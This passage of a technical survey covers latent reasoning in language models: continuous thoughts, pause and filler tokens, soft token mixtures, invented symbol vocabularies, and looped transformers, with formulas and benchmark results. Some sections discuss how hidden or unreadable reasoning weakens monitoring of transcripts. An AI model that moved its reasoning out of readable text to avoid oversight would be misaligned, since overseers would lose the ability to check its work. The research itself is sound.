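where *z*ₖ is the *k*-th thought and *s*ₖ is the written step. Because the decoder sees only that one thought, two identical thoughts can't both score well unless their steps are the same too. The error passes back through the decoder into the thoughts, so each gets a signal close at hand. Wei and colleagues discard the decoder after training, and inference is the same as in Coconut or CODI.

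With this loss, Coconut on GPT-2 rose from 36.6% to 44.8% on GSM8K, 2 points above a written chain, and it stayed stable at eight latent steps. CODI gained less, 0.6 points on GPT-2 and 3.4 on Llama 3.2 1B. The gain on CODI may be smaller still, since Yerram, He and Choi (2026) found an improvement of only 0.9 points when they reran plain CODI and SIM-CoT on the 1B model in *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models*. With full-sentence solutions, SIM-CoT scored 44.4%, below plain CODI's 47.8%.

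### Using the teacher's cache as a target

KaVa takes its targets from the teacher's key-value cache, which holds everything that later tokens can read from the written steps. Kuzina, Whatmough and colleagues (2025), in *KaVa*, build on PCCoT, which updates all its thoughts together over a few passes, and use 24 thoughts with three passes. Most equation-only solutions fit within 24 tokens, but full-sentence solutions are usually longer, so for those they first shrink the teacher's cache to the same length. For each layer and each attention head, they keep the 24 entries with the highest score

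*S* = 0.1 × importance + 0.9 × distinctness

Importance is how strongly the answer's tokens attend to the entry, and distinctness is how little the entry's key resembles the others. The student then learns to produce the same keys and values:

*L*(cache) = (1/2*M*) (‖*K*(teacher) − *K*(student)‖ + ‖*V*(teacher) − *V*(student)‖)

Here *M* is the number of thoughts, and the distance is either absolute or squared error, depending on the model and data. This term is added to CODI's three loss terms. At inference the model produces its own thoughts and doesn't need the teacher's cache or the scoring.

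With a long solution, each head keeps its own selection, so the target for one thought can combine a key from "35" in one head with a key from "×" in another. The student can still learn from this combined target, although it corresponds to no written token. On Llama 3.2 1B, CODI's matching loss alone gave 53.4%, the cache loss alone gave about 52%, and the two together gave 56.5%.

The cache helps most with full-sentence solutions, where earlier methods had struggled. On Qwen2.5 0.5B, switching from equation solutions to full-sentence ones cut CODI's accuracy from 37.5% to 20.2%, which is worse than not reasoning. Kuzina and colleagues report a much smaller drop for KaVa, from 46.9% to 44.4%. On Llama 3.2 3B, though, KaVa scored 60.0% with sentences, compared with 68.4% for a written chain.

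*LoRi*, by Solgi, Tian and Zhang (2026), also uses the teacher's whole reasoning process. They found that hidden states during reasoning vary mostly along a few directions, so they align the student with the teacher along those directions. On Llama and Qwen models, they report accuracy approaching that of written chains of thought, with the clearest gains on problems with many steps.

### A written token for every hidden position

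Fan and colleagues argue that these signals are still too indirect. In their looped method, LOTUS, the hidden positions between question and answer form six blocks of 25, one block per written step. If *E* is the learned starting input for the blocks and *h*⁽ᵗ⁾ is their hidden state after loop *t*, the update is

*h*⁽ᵗ⁾ = *f*(*E* + *h*⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾)

where *f* is the model, which can also attend to the question. After the sixth loop, the model's ordinary output layer must predict the right written token at every position. On the marble problem, the first five positions of block one have the targets 3, +, 4, = and 7, and the next block starts with 7, × and 5. The loss is

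*L* = *L*(answer) + λ*L*(step)

where *L*(step) is the average prediction loss over all those tokens. It scores each position separately, so on its own it wouldn't stop the model from mixing the start of one valid solution with the end of another. The answer loss discourages this, because the answer depends on all the blocks together.

At inference, the model runs the loops and writes only the answer. It never turns the hidden positions into tokens, although it could.

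On Llama 3.2 3B, LOTUS scored 70.0% on GSM8K, compared with 71.5% for a written chain of thought. Training the same looped model on the answer alone gave 63.3%, and adding CODI's matching loss to that gave 64.4%, so most of the improvement over earlier methods came from the token targets. The number of positions was just as important, with accuracy falling to 49.7% when each step had one position instead of 25.

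LOTUS therefore closes most of the gap without compressing the reasoning into fewer positions. It uses 150 hidden positions for equation-only solutions that average fewer than 30 tokens. It saves sequential work by running six loops over all the positions instead of a separate pass for each token. With full-sentence solutions, it scored 68.1% against 68.4% for a written chain, a difference well within the variation between runs.

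### The remaining gap

The table compares the methods on GSM8K when trained on equation-only solutions. Each cell gives the latent method's accuracy, followed by the accuracy of a written chain in the same comparison. The CODI results for the 3B and 8B models come from Wei and colleagues.

| Method | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODI | 43.7% / 44.1% | 55.6% / 61.6% | 60.8% / 71.5% | 61.1% / 71.7% |
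| CODI with SIM-CoT | 42.6% / 42.7% | 56.1% / 58.4% | 62.3% / 71.5% | 64.1% / 71.7% |
| KaVa | – | 56.5% / 61.6% | 65.7% / 73.2% | – |
| LOTUS | 44.1% / 42.7% | 57.3% / 58.4% | 70.0% / 71.5% | – |

On GPT-2, hidden reasoning has closed the accuracy gap with written chains of thought. At 3 billion parameters, the older methods trail by 7 to 11 points and LOTUS by 1.5. The LOTUS gap depends on the baseline, and would be about 3 points if measured against the 73.2% that Kuzina and colleagues report for a written chain on the same model. The older methods' gap grows up to 3 billion parameters but not from there to 8 billion, where SIM-CoT trails by 7.6 points.

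Latent methods do better on problems with fewer steps. On SVAMP, a set of simpler word problems, the 8B model with SIM-CoT scored 79.4%, compared with 73.1% for the written chain.

GSM8K scores may also overstate how well these models reason, because their training data are repetitive. GPT-4 generated most of the 385,000 problems by imitating existing ones, and Yerram and colleagues found that more than half reduce to 100 distinct structures. When they held some structures out of training, CODI solved only 27.1% of the three-step problems with unfamiliar structures and 13.8% of the four-step ones. Their own method, C-MTP, scored 42.9% and 24.0%. It feeds back an average of several word embeddings instead of a hidden state and learns to predict the words in each average.

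The largest gap appears on MATH, a set of competition problems. Yerram and colleagues trained small models on the models' own correct solutions, which are far longer than the usual GSM8K training examples. Llama 3.2 1B scored 23.8% with a written chain and 9.9% with the best version of CODI. Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 52.8% and 14.5%. With C-MTP, Llama scored 7.4% and Qwen 14.2%. C-MTP usually produced sensible words but got the arithmetic wrong or dropped a sign, and it couldn't recover from the mistake. With CODI, both models did best with ten latent thoughts and got worse with twenty.

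LOTUS was not part of that comparison, and its main results are all on school arithmetic. The Qwen model's written solutions to MATH problems average 547 tokens, so a method that needs one hidden position per written token would have to run several hundred positions in parallel.

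## Blended word embeddings and invented symbols

A continuous thought can be any vector, so a model has to learn how to use it and people have no direct way to read it. Other designs limit the model's next input to a symbol with no content, a mixture of ordinary word embeddings, a symbol from a small invented vocabulary, or a normal word combined with the previous hidden state. Some of these designs need no training, so researchers have tried them on models hundreds of times larger than the GPT-2 model used in the main Coconut experiments.

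### Pause and filler tokens

Pause tokens are the empty placeholders that served as a control for Coconut. The system ignores the model's output until after the last pause. Ten pauses after the marble problem would give every layer ten more hidden states to compute before the model produces 29. *Catch Your Breath* (2025) describes pauses as adding width to a model, whereas looping adds depth.

In *Think before you speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) trained a 1-billion-parameter model with pause tokens at random places in its pretraining text, and again during fine-tuning. They left the pauses out of the loss, so the model never had to predict one. It beat a model trained without pauses on eight of nine tasks. The largest gain was 18 points on SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase from a given passage, but GSM8K accuracy rose only from 7.5% to 8.5%. Adding pauses only during fine-tuning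 gave smaller gains on about five tasks and lowered GSM8K accuracy. *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics* (2026) uses the same loss and distinguishes methods by where they insert the pauses.

Filler tokens apply the same idea with an ordinary symbol, such as a dot. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) used a task called 3SUM to test what kind of computation dots can support. The model is given a list of short digit strings and must decide whether any three of them add up to zeros when carries are ignored. The strings 14, 25 and 71 qualify because each column adds up to 10, leaving a 0 once the carry is dropped. A four-layer model reached 100% accuracy with dots. Without them, its accuracy was well below that on longer lists, even after five times as many training steps.

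Dots suit this task because its parts are independent. At each dot, the model can add a different pair of strings in one layer, then search the list in the next layer for a third string that completes the sum. This takes many positions but few layers. Dots can't replace written steps when each step needs the previous result, because dots add no depth.

The model also needed training data with written solutions that listed the pair sums separately. It did not learn to use the dots from solutions whose later steps depended on earlier ones. Most human reasoning has such dependent steps, which may be why Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler.

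Some newer models do gain from filler tokens without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), 50 counting tokens raised Kimi K2's accuracy on two-fact addition from 27.3% to 35.6%, and filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on a letter-position task from 61% to 70%. Filler placed before the question had no effect, as expected, because tokens there can't attend to the question.

The benefit is fragile. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports tests of 17 kinds of filler on Qwen3.5-397B. On four-digit multiplication, the model scored zero without worked examples, with or without filler. With ten worked examples it could do the task, but adding about a hundred tokens of the word "pause" cut its accuracy by 78.9 points. Some fillers also made the model stop using the short answer format of the examples, so the losses are not only due to arithmetic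 errors.

A reader of the transcript would see a row of dots, which shows how many extra positions there were but not what the model did in them. Readable text can also serve as filler. In a second task, Pfau and colleagues had the model repeat its input between the dots, to mimic a chatbot that restates the question before answering.

### Soft Thinking

Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, replace each sampled word of the reasoning with a soft token, a weighted mixture of word embeddings. The weights are the model's own probabilities for the next word:

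*u*ₜ₊₁ = Σₖ *p*ₖ *e*(*k*)

Suppose the model has worked out that each box holds 7 marbles and is choosing its next word. With made-up embeddings of two numbers each, the calculation looks like this:

| Candidate | Probability | Embedding | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| times | 0.6 | (2, 0) | (1.2, 0) |
| multiplied | 0.3 | (1, 1) | (0.3, 0.3) |
| minus | 0.1 | (−1, 3) | (−0.1, 0.3) |
| Soft token | | | (1.4, 0.6) |

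The next input is (1.4, 0.6), which matches none of the three embeddings. The real system mixes the embeddings of the 10 or 15 most likely words. When the end-of-reasoning marker becomes the most likely token, the model switches to normal word sampling to write its answer.

The method needs no training because it mixes embeddings that the model already uses. When Zhang and colleagues fed raw hidden states back into QwQ-32B without training, as a crude version of Coconut, the model solved none of the AIME 2024 problems. They point out that small models usually use the same matrix for input embeddings and output scores, which keeps final hidden states and embeddings in a similar space, while models above about 7 billion parameters usually don't. This difference may partly explain why Coconut gained so little on Llama 3 8B.

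The hope is that a soft token lets the model follow several lines of reasoning at once. The true chance of reaching 29 is an average over the possible next words:

*p*(29) = 0.6 *p*(29 | times) + 0.3 *p*(29 | multiplied) + 0.1 *p*(29 | minus)

At every step, Soft Thinking replaces the three terms with a single evaluation at the mixed input. The two calculations agree only if the model's output is linear in its input. Transformers are nonlinear, so the argument depends on the approximation being good enough in practice.

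Long runs of soft tokens can also make a model repeat itself, since it wasn't trained on such inputs. A rule called Cold Stop therefore ends the reasoning once the model has been confident for a set number of steps in a row. A step counts as confident if its entropy, −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ, is below a threshold. Zhang and colleagues tried thresholds between 0.01 and 0.2, so the step in the example, with an entropy of about 0.90, would not count as confident.

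QwQ-32B's average score on four mathematics and science tests rose from 83.84% to 86.32%, with 11.6% fewer tokens. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B gained 1.71 points and used 22.4% fewer tokens. Gains on coding tests were under a point.

These savings were measured only on correct answers, and the researchers chose the Cold Stop settings that scored best. Without Cold Stop, QwQ-32B's score on AIME 2024 dropped from 83.33% to 73.33%, below the 76.88% it got with ordinary reasoning. The 10-point drop equals three of the test's 30 problems.

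### Which word the model follows

In *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran Zhang and colleagues' code on three 32-billion-parameter models and found that it usually did worse than ordinary sampling. The table gives average scores over eight tests of mathematics, science and coding.

| Model | Ordinary sampling | Always the likeliest word | Soft Thinking | Soft Thinking with noise |
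|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.5% | 71.6% | 72.1% | 79.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 82.4% | 82.6% | 80.1% | 83.0% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 83.0% | 76.9% | 79.2% | 83.4% |

To see why, they ran QwQ-32B on each reasoning step three times, once with the soft token, once with only its most likely word, and once with only its second most likely word. Across nearly a million steps, the soft token led to almost the same predictions as the most likely word. Predictions from the second word often differed from the soft token's by as much as the measure allows.

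They also mixed two words with different meanings at 60% and 40%, and converted the hidden states at each layer into words. Continuations of both words appeared in the first two or three layers, then the continuation of the 40% word faded. In the marble example, the model would continue as if it had read "times", and the "minus" continuation would fade within the same forward pass.

Soft Thinking therefore behaves much like always picking the likeliest word, which tends to produce generic and repetitive text. Wu, Lu and colleagues fix this by adding random noise to the weights:

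*w*ₖ = exp((*g*ₖ + log *p*ₖ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((*g*ⱼ + log *p*ⱼ)/τ)

Each *g*ₖ is a fresh draw from the Gumbel distribution, and τ controls how evenly the weight spreads. If the draws for "times", "multiplied" and "minus" are −0.2, 0.1 and 2.0, with τ at 0.5, the weights become 0.27, 0.12 and 0.61, so "minus" now has the largest weight. Over many draws, each word has the largest weight at a rate equal to its original probability, as in ordinary sampling.

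The noise restores sampling and keeps some of the mixture. Most of the recovery in the table comes from the sampling, and the mixture adds at most about 1 point. The noise also gives every soft token a definite probability, so soft tokens can be trained with rewards, as in *SofT-GRPO* (2025).

A person can read a Soft Thinking trace by printing the most likely word at each step. For 43 × 34, this gives a fluent solution of 96 tokens, compared with 157 for ordinary reasoning. The printout leaves out the other words in each mixture, but this usually loses little if models mostly follow the most likely one.

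Mixture of Inputs is a close variant that keeps the sampled word. Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling*, sample a word as usual, then give word *k* the weight

*w*ₖ = (*H* *p*ₖ + (β + 1 − *H*) *y*ₖ)/(β + 1)

where *y*ₖ is 1 for the sampled word and 0 for the rest, and β is a setting. *H* is the entropy divided by its largest possible value, so the mixture is softer when the model is unsure. If the model samples "times" in the marble example, with β at 1 and a vocabulary of 150,000, "times" gets about 98.5% of the weight. Most inputs are therefore very close to a normal word.

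Mixture of Inputs raised scores by an average of 1.8 points across four models and four tests, with improvements in 15 of the 16 cases. On two of the tests, the researchers reported the best setting for each method, and their method had an extra setting to tune. Weighting words by probability alone, which is Soft Thinking's formula, lowered QwQ-32B's average from 72.86% to 60.96%. The transcript from Mixture of Inputs contains every sampled word and omits only the small weights on the alternatives.

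### Reasoning in invented symbols

Abstract Chain-of-Thought returns to sampling one token at a time, but from a vocabulary with no assigned meaning. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) add 64 new tokens to an existing model, labelled A to Z, then AA and so on. The model writes up to 128 of them before it answers in normal text. With only 64 to choose from, each token can carry at most 6 bits, less than half as much as an ordinary word token can, so any advantage over written reasoning can't come from fitting more into each token.

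The new tokens start with random embeddings, so the model has to learn a use for them. Training repeats two steps for three rounds:

1. The model sees a question, a written solution, a string of abstract tokens and the answer, in that order. The abstract tokens can attend to the written solution but the answer can't, so anything the answer takes from the solution has to pass through the hidden states at the abstract tokens. In the first round the string is random, and afterwards the model generates it.
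2. The written solution disappears. The model generates abstract tokens from the question alone and trains on them together with the correct answer.

Reinforcement learning then makes strings that lead to good answers more likely. The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-8B, with the average number of tokens, including the answer, in brackets. GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

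| Model | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 82.4% (1,205) | 44.9% (767) | 23.3% (3,981) |
| Trained to reason in words | 92.6% (1,671) | 51.5% (1,382) | 25.6% (9,343) |
| Trained to reason in abstract tokens | 90.8% (144) | 50.5% (174) | 24.4% (3,438) |

On MATH-500, the model comes within 2 points of written reasoning with less than a tenth of the tokens. Stepwise internalisation, which uses no reasoning tokens, scores slightly lower, at 88.6% with 169 tokens. Fine-tuning with pause tokens gave 78.6%, worse than the model without fine-tuning. On AIME, the abstract part can't exceed 128 tokens, so more than 3,300 of the 3,438 tokens were ordinary text in the answer. The model probably did much of its reasoning on those problems in words.

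Shuffling the symbols lowered the MATH-500 score from 90.6% to 82.8%, about the model's score before training, so their order matters and they are more than filler. A few symbols account for most of the use, much as a few common words do in natural language.

A reader would see a string such as "C AE F A BB D", followed by an ordinary answer. The string records every symbol the model sampled, and researchers can count, shuffle or cut the symbols. But no dictionary exists for them, and Ramji and colleagues leave the question of what they mean to future work.

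### The full-bandwidth transformer

The full-bandwidth transformer of Wang and colleagues samples ordinary words throughout and uses each one to filter the previous hidden state:

*u*ₜ₊₁ = (*W*₁*h*ₜ) ⊙ σ(*W*₂*e*(*x*ₜ₊₁))

*W*₁ and *W*₂ are learned matrices, σ turns each number into a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The hidden state supplies the content, and the word determines how much of each entry is kept. Wang and colleagues chose this gate over simple addition because they feared that a model could learn to ignore the hidden state and use only the word. In a smaller experiment, addition worked about as well and showed no such problem. Generating text with the gate was 2.3% slower than without it.

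The researchers tested whether the first layer receives more information. Each test prompt gave a required count and a completed count, followed by irrelevant lines and a colon. A simple classifier given the vector entering the first layer at the colon could tell whether the counts matched with 99.6% accuracy, compared with roughly chance for an ordinary input. As the researchers note, this doesn't prove that the model uses the information. Better evidence comes from MATH-500, where the version with the most training, after instruction tuning, scored 49.0% with feedback and 45.4% with the feedback switched off. An ordinary model trained on the same text scored 46.4%.

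Feedback also often shortened the solutions that a 1-billion-parameter base model wrote for MATH-500 problems with no examples in its prompt. When asked for the last nonzero digit of 137/500, the model wrote out more than 300 tokens of long division without feedback, but with feedback it wrote 0.274 immediately and answered 4. The average effect can be small. In one set of base-model runs, the median solution fell only from 486 to 467 tokens.

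The effect weakened after instruction tuning, and in the 137/500 example it vanished. Wang and colleagues suspect the training examples caused this, because they came from models that spell out every step and taught the tuned model to do the same. They suggest training the model on its own solutions instead, but haven't tried it. Xiong and colleagues later widened the hidden channel further by letting each layer also read the previous position's outputs from blocks at its own depth or above.

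A full-bandwidth transcript still contains every word the model sampled, but a reader can't check a division that the model never wrote down. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes monitoring harder. The hidden path also adds to opaque serial depth, the length of the longest run of dependent steps that passes through no readable text.

One ordinary pass over a saved transcript also no longer restores the model's cache, because the original inputs included hidden states. In a test on four solutions, three parallel passes brought the keys and values to within about 1.2% of the originals. Someone with access to the model can therefore recover a close approximation of the hidden states behind a transcript.

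## Running the same layers several times

Looped models add depth at each position, whereas most of the designs so far change what one position passes to the next. Huginn, the 3.5-billion-parameter model that Geiping and colleagues built, is a good main example because each of its parts has a separate function.

### Opening layers, core and closing layers

Huginn has only eight layers. Two opening layers encode the input, a core of four layers runs *r* times, and two closing layers turn the result into a prediction. For a text *x*, the whole computation is

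*e* = *P*(*x*)

*s*₀ ~ *N*(0, σ²)

*s*ᵢ = *R*(*e*, *s*ᵢ₋₁), for *i* = 1, …, *r*

*p* = *C*(*s*ᵣ)

*P* stands for the opening layers, *R* for the core and *C* for the closing layers. The encoded input is *e*, the state after *i* loops is *s*ᵢ, and *p* holds the probabilities for the next token. Both *e* and *s*ᵢ contain one vector of 5,280 numbers for each token position. In the second line, the starting state is random noise.

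Each loop first concatenates a position's two vectors, from *e* and *s*ᵢ₋₁, into a single vector of 10,560 numbers. A learned matrix reduces this to 5,280 numbers, and the result goes through the four core layers, where attention works as usual. Adding the two vectors worked equally well in small models, but concatenating them worked best at full size. With 32 loops, roughly the average in training, the effective depth is 2 + 4×32 + 2 = 132 layers.

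The same four layers have to handle both the addition and the multiplication in the marble problem, so they must learn operations useful at any point in a calculation. The core doesn't receive the loop number. When Geiping and colleagues supplied it, the models could no longer run for more loops than they were trained with.

Only the middle layers repeat, because earlier researchers found that these layers are largely interchangeable in ordinary transformers, while the first and last layers behave differently.

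### Why every loop needs the input

We can find the square root of 2 by taking any positive guess *g* and repeatedly replacing it with (*g* + 2/*g*)/2. Starting from 1 gives 1.5, 1.417 and 1.414. Starting from 3 gives 1.833, 1.462 and 1.415. The first guess soon has little effect on the result, but every step must use the 2. In Huginn, *e* corresponds to the 2 and *s* to the guess.

If the question entered only through *s*₀, a core that stopped depending on *s*₀ would lose the question too. Geiping and colleagues make the same point about gradient descent, which needs the data at every step. The random start encourages the core to rely on *e*, since *s*₀ contains nothing useful. To check this, they started Huginn from several random states, and the later states followed similar paths.

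Ouro manages without re-injection, but with only four loops it has less need of a process that settles down over dozens of them.

### From one layer to a whole stack

The idea of looping a transformer goes back to Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Transformers*. Their model applies a single layer again and again to every position in parallel:

*H*ₜ = Layer(*H*ₜ₋₁ + *P*ₜ)

*H*ₜ is the set of hidden states after *t* loops, and *P*ₜ is a fixed pattern that marks both the position and, unlike in Huginn, the loop number. (The original was a translation-style model with one such layer for reading and another for writing.)

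Dehghani's team wanted a model that could learn a repeated procedure and apply it to longer inputs. They trained it to copy strings of 40 digits and tested it on strings of 400. Looping helped the model generalise, and it got 91% of the characters right, compared with 53% for an ordinary transformer. But it didn't learn the exact procedure. It copied only 35% of the strings without an error, and when tested on addition, it got only 2% of the sums entirely right.

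Newer models repeat several layers at a time:

| Model | Distinct layers | What repeats | Usual loop count | Effective depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 8 | The middle 4 | 32 | 132 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 22 | The whole stack | 2 | 44 |
| Ouro 1.4B | 24 | The whole stack | 4 | 96 |
| Ouro 2.6B | 48 | The whole stack | 4 | 192 |

When the whole stack repeats, its bottom layer has to accept word embeddings on the first loop and the stack's own output on later ones. Its top layer has to produce states useful both for predicting a word and for further processing. Huginn gives these jobs to separate layers, but this leaves it few distinct layers for everything else, so it needs many loops to reach a similar depth.

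*Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), the technical report from the Nanbeige LLM Lab at the recruitment company Boss Zhipin, says the model loops only twice because more passes brought marginal gains and made training much slower and less stable. These models differ in data and size as well as layout, so we can't tell from their scores which layout is better.

### Deciding when to stop

A model with a fixed loop count uses as much computation to predict an obvious "the" as to predict the 29 in the marble problem. Researchers have tried several ways of letting the count vary.

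Dehghani and colleagues used Adaptive Computation Time, which Alex Graves introduced for recurrent networks in 2016. After each loop, a small learned function turns each position's state into a halting probability. The model adds up each position's probabilities across loops and stops updating that position once the total passes a threshold. With probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 and a threshold of 0.9, the position stops on the third loop, when the total reaches 1.1. Its state then stays fixed while other positions continue, up to a maximum number of loops.

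On simple reading tasks, the model averaged 2.3 loops per position when the answer depended on one fact, 3.1 for two facts and 3.8 for three. In a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it averaged 8.2 loops and beat versions fixed at eight or nine loops, so its advantage did not come just from looping more. On translation, adaptive halting made results slightly worse.

Learned halting has often been hard to get right. *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) quotes the developers of PonderNet, a 2021 successor, who called the original method "notably unstable", and describes a broader trend of leaving it out. In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, a model had to decide whether one node in a network could be reached from another. Its learned loop count barely rose as the paths got longer, and accuracy fell to chance from eight links onward. *Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models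 via Looping* (2026) similarly reports a controller that responded more to the length of the input than to how much reasoning the input needed.

Mixture-of-Recursions, a 2025 design, uses a router to decide how many times each token goes through the looped layers. The router is a small network that takes each token's hidden state as input and is trained with the rest of the model. Raschka describes two versions. In one, the router selects which tokens to process at each loop, and tokens that drop out don't return. In the other, it assigns every token one, two or three passes at the start. With the same training compute, an ordinary transformer did best at the smallest size, 135 million parameters. At larger sizes, Mixture-of-Recursions caught up and often did better, mostly when training compute was low. Part of this improvement comes from training on more text, since skipping loops lets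 the model process more tokens for the same compute.

Ouro has an exit gate, which computes a value between 0 and 1 from the state after each loop:

λₜ = σ(linear(*h*ₜ))

This is the chance of leaving at loop *t* for a token that has got that far. The chance of leaving at exactly loop *t* is therefore

*p*ₜ = λₜ(1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)…(1 − λₜ₋₁)

and the last loop gets whatever probability remains. With made-up gate values, the calculation looks like this:

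| Loop | Gate value | Chance of leaving here | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| 4 | – | 0.18 | 1.00 |

The token exits at the first loop where the running total reaches a threshold *q*. A threshold of 0.5 gives two loops here, 0.8 gives three and 1 gives all four. Whoever runs the model can change *q* without retraining it.

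Extra training taught the gate to predict whether another loop would reduce the error. It then reached about 66% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many school and university subjects, with an average of 2.5 loops. The smaller Ouro model scores 60.4% with two loops for every token and 66.7% with three, so the gate uses about half a loop less than the three-loop setting and scores less than a point lower. A much simpler rule, which stops when the hidden state changes little from one loop to the next, came within one or two points of the gate.

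Most users won't get these savings. The default threshold in ByteDance's *Ouro 2.6B* model card is 1.0, which makes the model use every loop. According to the card, vLLM, a popular program for running models quickly, does not support early exit. Lowering the threshold may not help either, because Raschka found that the released code computes all the loops before choosing which one supplies the output.

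Huginn needs no gate. After each loop it can compute a prediction and compare it with the previous one, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*D* = Σₖ *p*(*k*) log(*p*(*k*)/*q*(*k*))

Here *p* and *q* are the new and old probabilities of each token *k*. Geiping and colleagues stop the loop when *D* falls below 0.0005. Suppose only two tokens are possible. If the probability of the token 29 rises from 0.90 to 0.91, *D* is about 0.0006 and the model loops again. If it then rises to 0.915, *D* is below 0.0002 and the model stops.

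A token that stops early leaves no cache entries for the deeper loops. Later tokens attend to its deepest available entry instead, which works because the same weights produce the keys and values on every loop. On a conversation test, early stopping lowered the score only slightly, from 5.63 to 5.56 out of 10.

The rule detects when a prediction has settled, whether or not it is correct. Huginn took an average of 3.5 more loops on moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics questions, but this does not show that the mathematics questions were easier for it to answer correctly.

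### Which tasks gain from more loops

The fully trained Huginn solves none of the GSM8K problems with one loop and 42.1% with 32. It writes out its steps in both cases, so the loops supplement the written chain of thought rather than replace it. On HellaSwag, which tests common sense by asking for the most likely continuation of a passage, Huginn comes close to its best score after eight loops. Geiping and colleagues report that accuracy on GSM8K and on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, keeps rising well past that point.

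Their own results for HellaSwag are inconsistent, however. A separate table gives 45.1% for eight loops, 48.7% for sixteen and 65.2% for 32, so the score was still rising sharply after sixteen loops. The scoring rule may have changed between rows, because scores on OpenBookQA, a science test, show a similar jump at the same point. SciQ, which mostly tests recall of scientific facts, levels off early more clearly. Its score rises from 84.8% with four loops to 91.5% with eight, then reaches 93.6% with sixteen and 93.5% with 32.

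The number of useful loops also depends on what is in the prompt. On a set of hard school science questions, Huginn stopped improving after 8 to 12 loops when it saw no worked examples. It benefited from about 20 loops with one example and from 32 with 25 to 50 examples. The model seems to use the extra loops to process the added context.

To separate the effect of looping from that of the training data, the researchers also trained a version that runs the core only once. After training on 180 billion tokens, this version solved 2.2% of GSM8K, compared with 10.2% for the looped version. On SciQ, the scores were 73.2% and 80.6%. These results show that looping the core helps, but not that it is the best use of the computation, because the looped version was 132 layers deep and the other only eight.

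Ouro's scores rise steeply up to four loops, the number used for most of its training, and then fall. The base models were tested on MMLU, and the Thinking models on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems that they solve with written reasoning.

| Model and test | 1 loop | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B, MMLU | 41.2% | 60.4% | 66.7% | 67.5% | 66.6% | 64.5% |
| Ouro 2.6B, MMLU | 51.6% | 67.6% | 73.6% | 74.6% | 74.4% | 72.2% |
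| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, OlympiadBench | 2.2% | 59.7% | 70.7% | 71.6% | 72.3% | 66.8% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, OlympiadBench | 19.0% | 68.6% | 75.6% | 76.4% | 71.9% | 39.3% |

Running the larger Thinking model for eight loops nearly halves its score. The drop is much smaller on MMLU, probably because each question needs only one short answer, while slightly worse predictions at each token can make a long solution go wrong.

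Ouro does badly with one loop because training prepared its layers to run several times, so the first column doesn't show how an ordinary model would score. Qwen2.5 1.5B, which has about as many parameters as the smaller Ouro and doesn't loop, scores 61.0% on MMLU. To measure what looping adds, researchers have to train looped and ordinary models separately under the same conditions.

### Better reasoning, but no more stored facts

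Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The 4th Dimension for Scaling Model Size*, ran one such comparison. They measured storage by training models of 5 to 20 million parameters to memorise a fixed sequence of 640,000 random numbers, each with 50,257 possible values. The sequence contains 640,000 × log₂(50,257), or about 10 million bits. They calculated the amount that a model had absorbed as

Δ*H* = *H*₁ − *H*₂

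where *H*₁ is the information in the sequence and *H*₂ is the total entropy of the model's predictions. Storage grew in proportion to the number of parameters but hardly changed when they ran the same layers two or three times. One weakness is that *H*₂ measures how sure the model is and not whether it is correct, so confident mistakes would count as stored knowledge.

The reasoning test used synthetic word problems that take 15 arithmetic operations. A four-layer model with 50 million parameters solved 46.3% of them. Repeating its layers to an effective depth of 12 raised this to 62.1%, about the same as the 61.2% for an ordinary 12-layer model with three times the parameters. The models wrote out their solutions, so this is another case of repeated layers improving written reasoning. Repetition didn't always help, and in one arrangement accuracy was lower at an effective depth of 32 than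 at 16.

Zhu and colleagues, who developed Ouro, tested how much information models could store from invented biographies, each giving a person's gender, birth date, university, subject and employer. They scored the probability that a model gave to the correct details, which avoids the problem with confident mistakes. Models with one loop and models with four both stored about 2 bits per parameter.

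They then tested how well models can use their knowledge. The models had to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions, with every result reduced to its remainder after division by 23, and give the answer without writing any steps. The columns show the number of operations.

| Layers × loops | 10 | 16 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 1 | 93.6% | 94.4% | 34.8% |
| 3 × 1 | 75.4% | 29.8% | 11.0% |
| 2 × 6 | 98.1% | 96.3% | 78.0% |
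| 3 × 4 | 97.9% | 95.8% | 92.2% |
| 6 × 2 | 93.4% | 88.5% | 35.1% |

The improvement over three layers run once is expected from the extra depth. The gap between 92.2% and 34.8% is more surprising, because both models are 12 layers deep and the ordinary one has four times as many distinct layers. Twelve distinct layers could do anything that three repeated layers do by holding four copies of them, so the ordinary model must have failed to learn the procedure during training. The researchers suggest that sharing weights leaves fewer possibilities to search through, which makes a repeated procedure easier to find.

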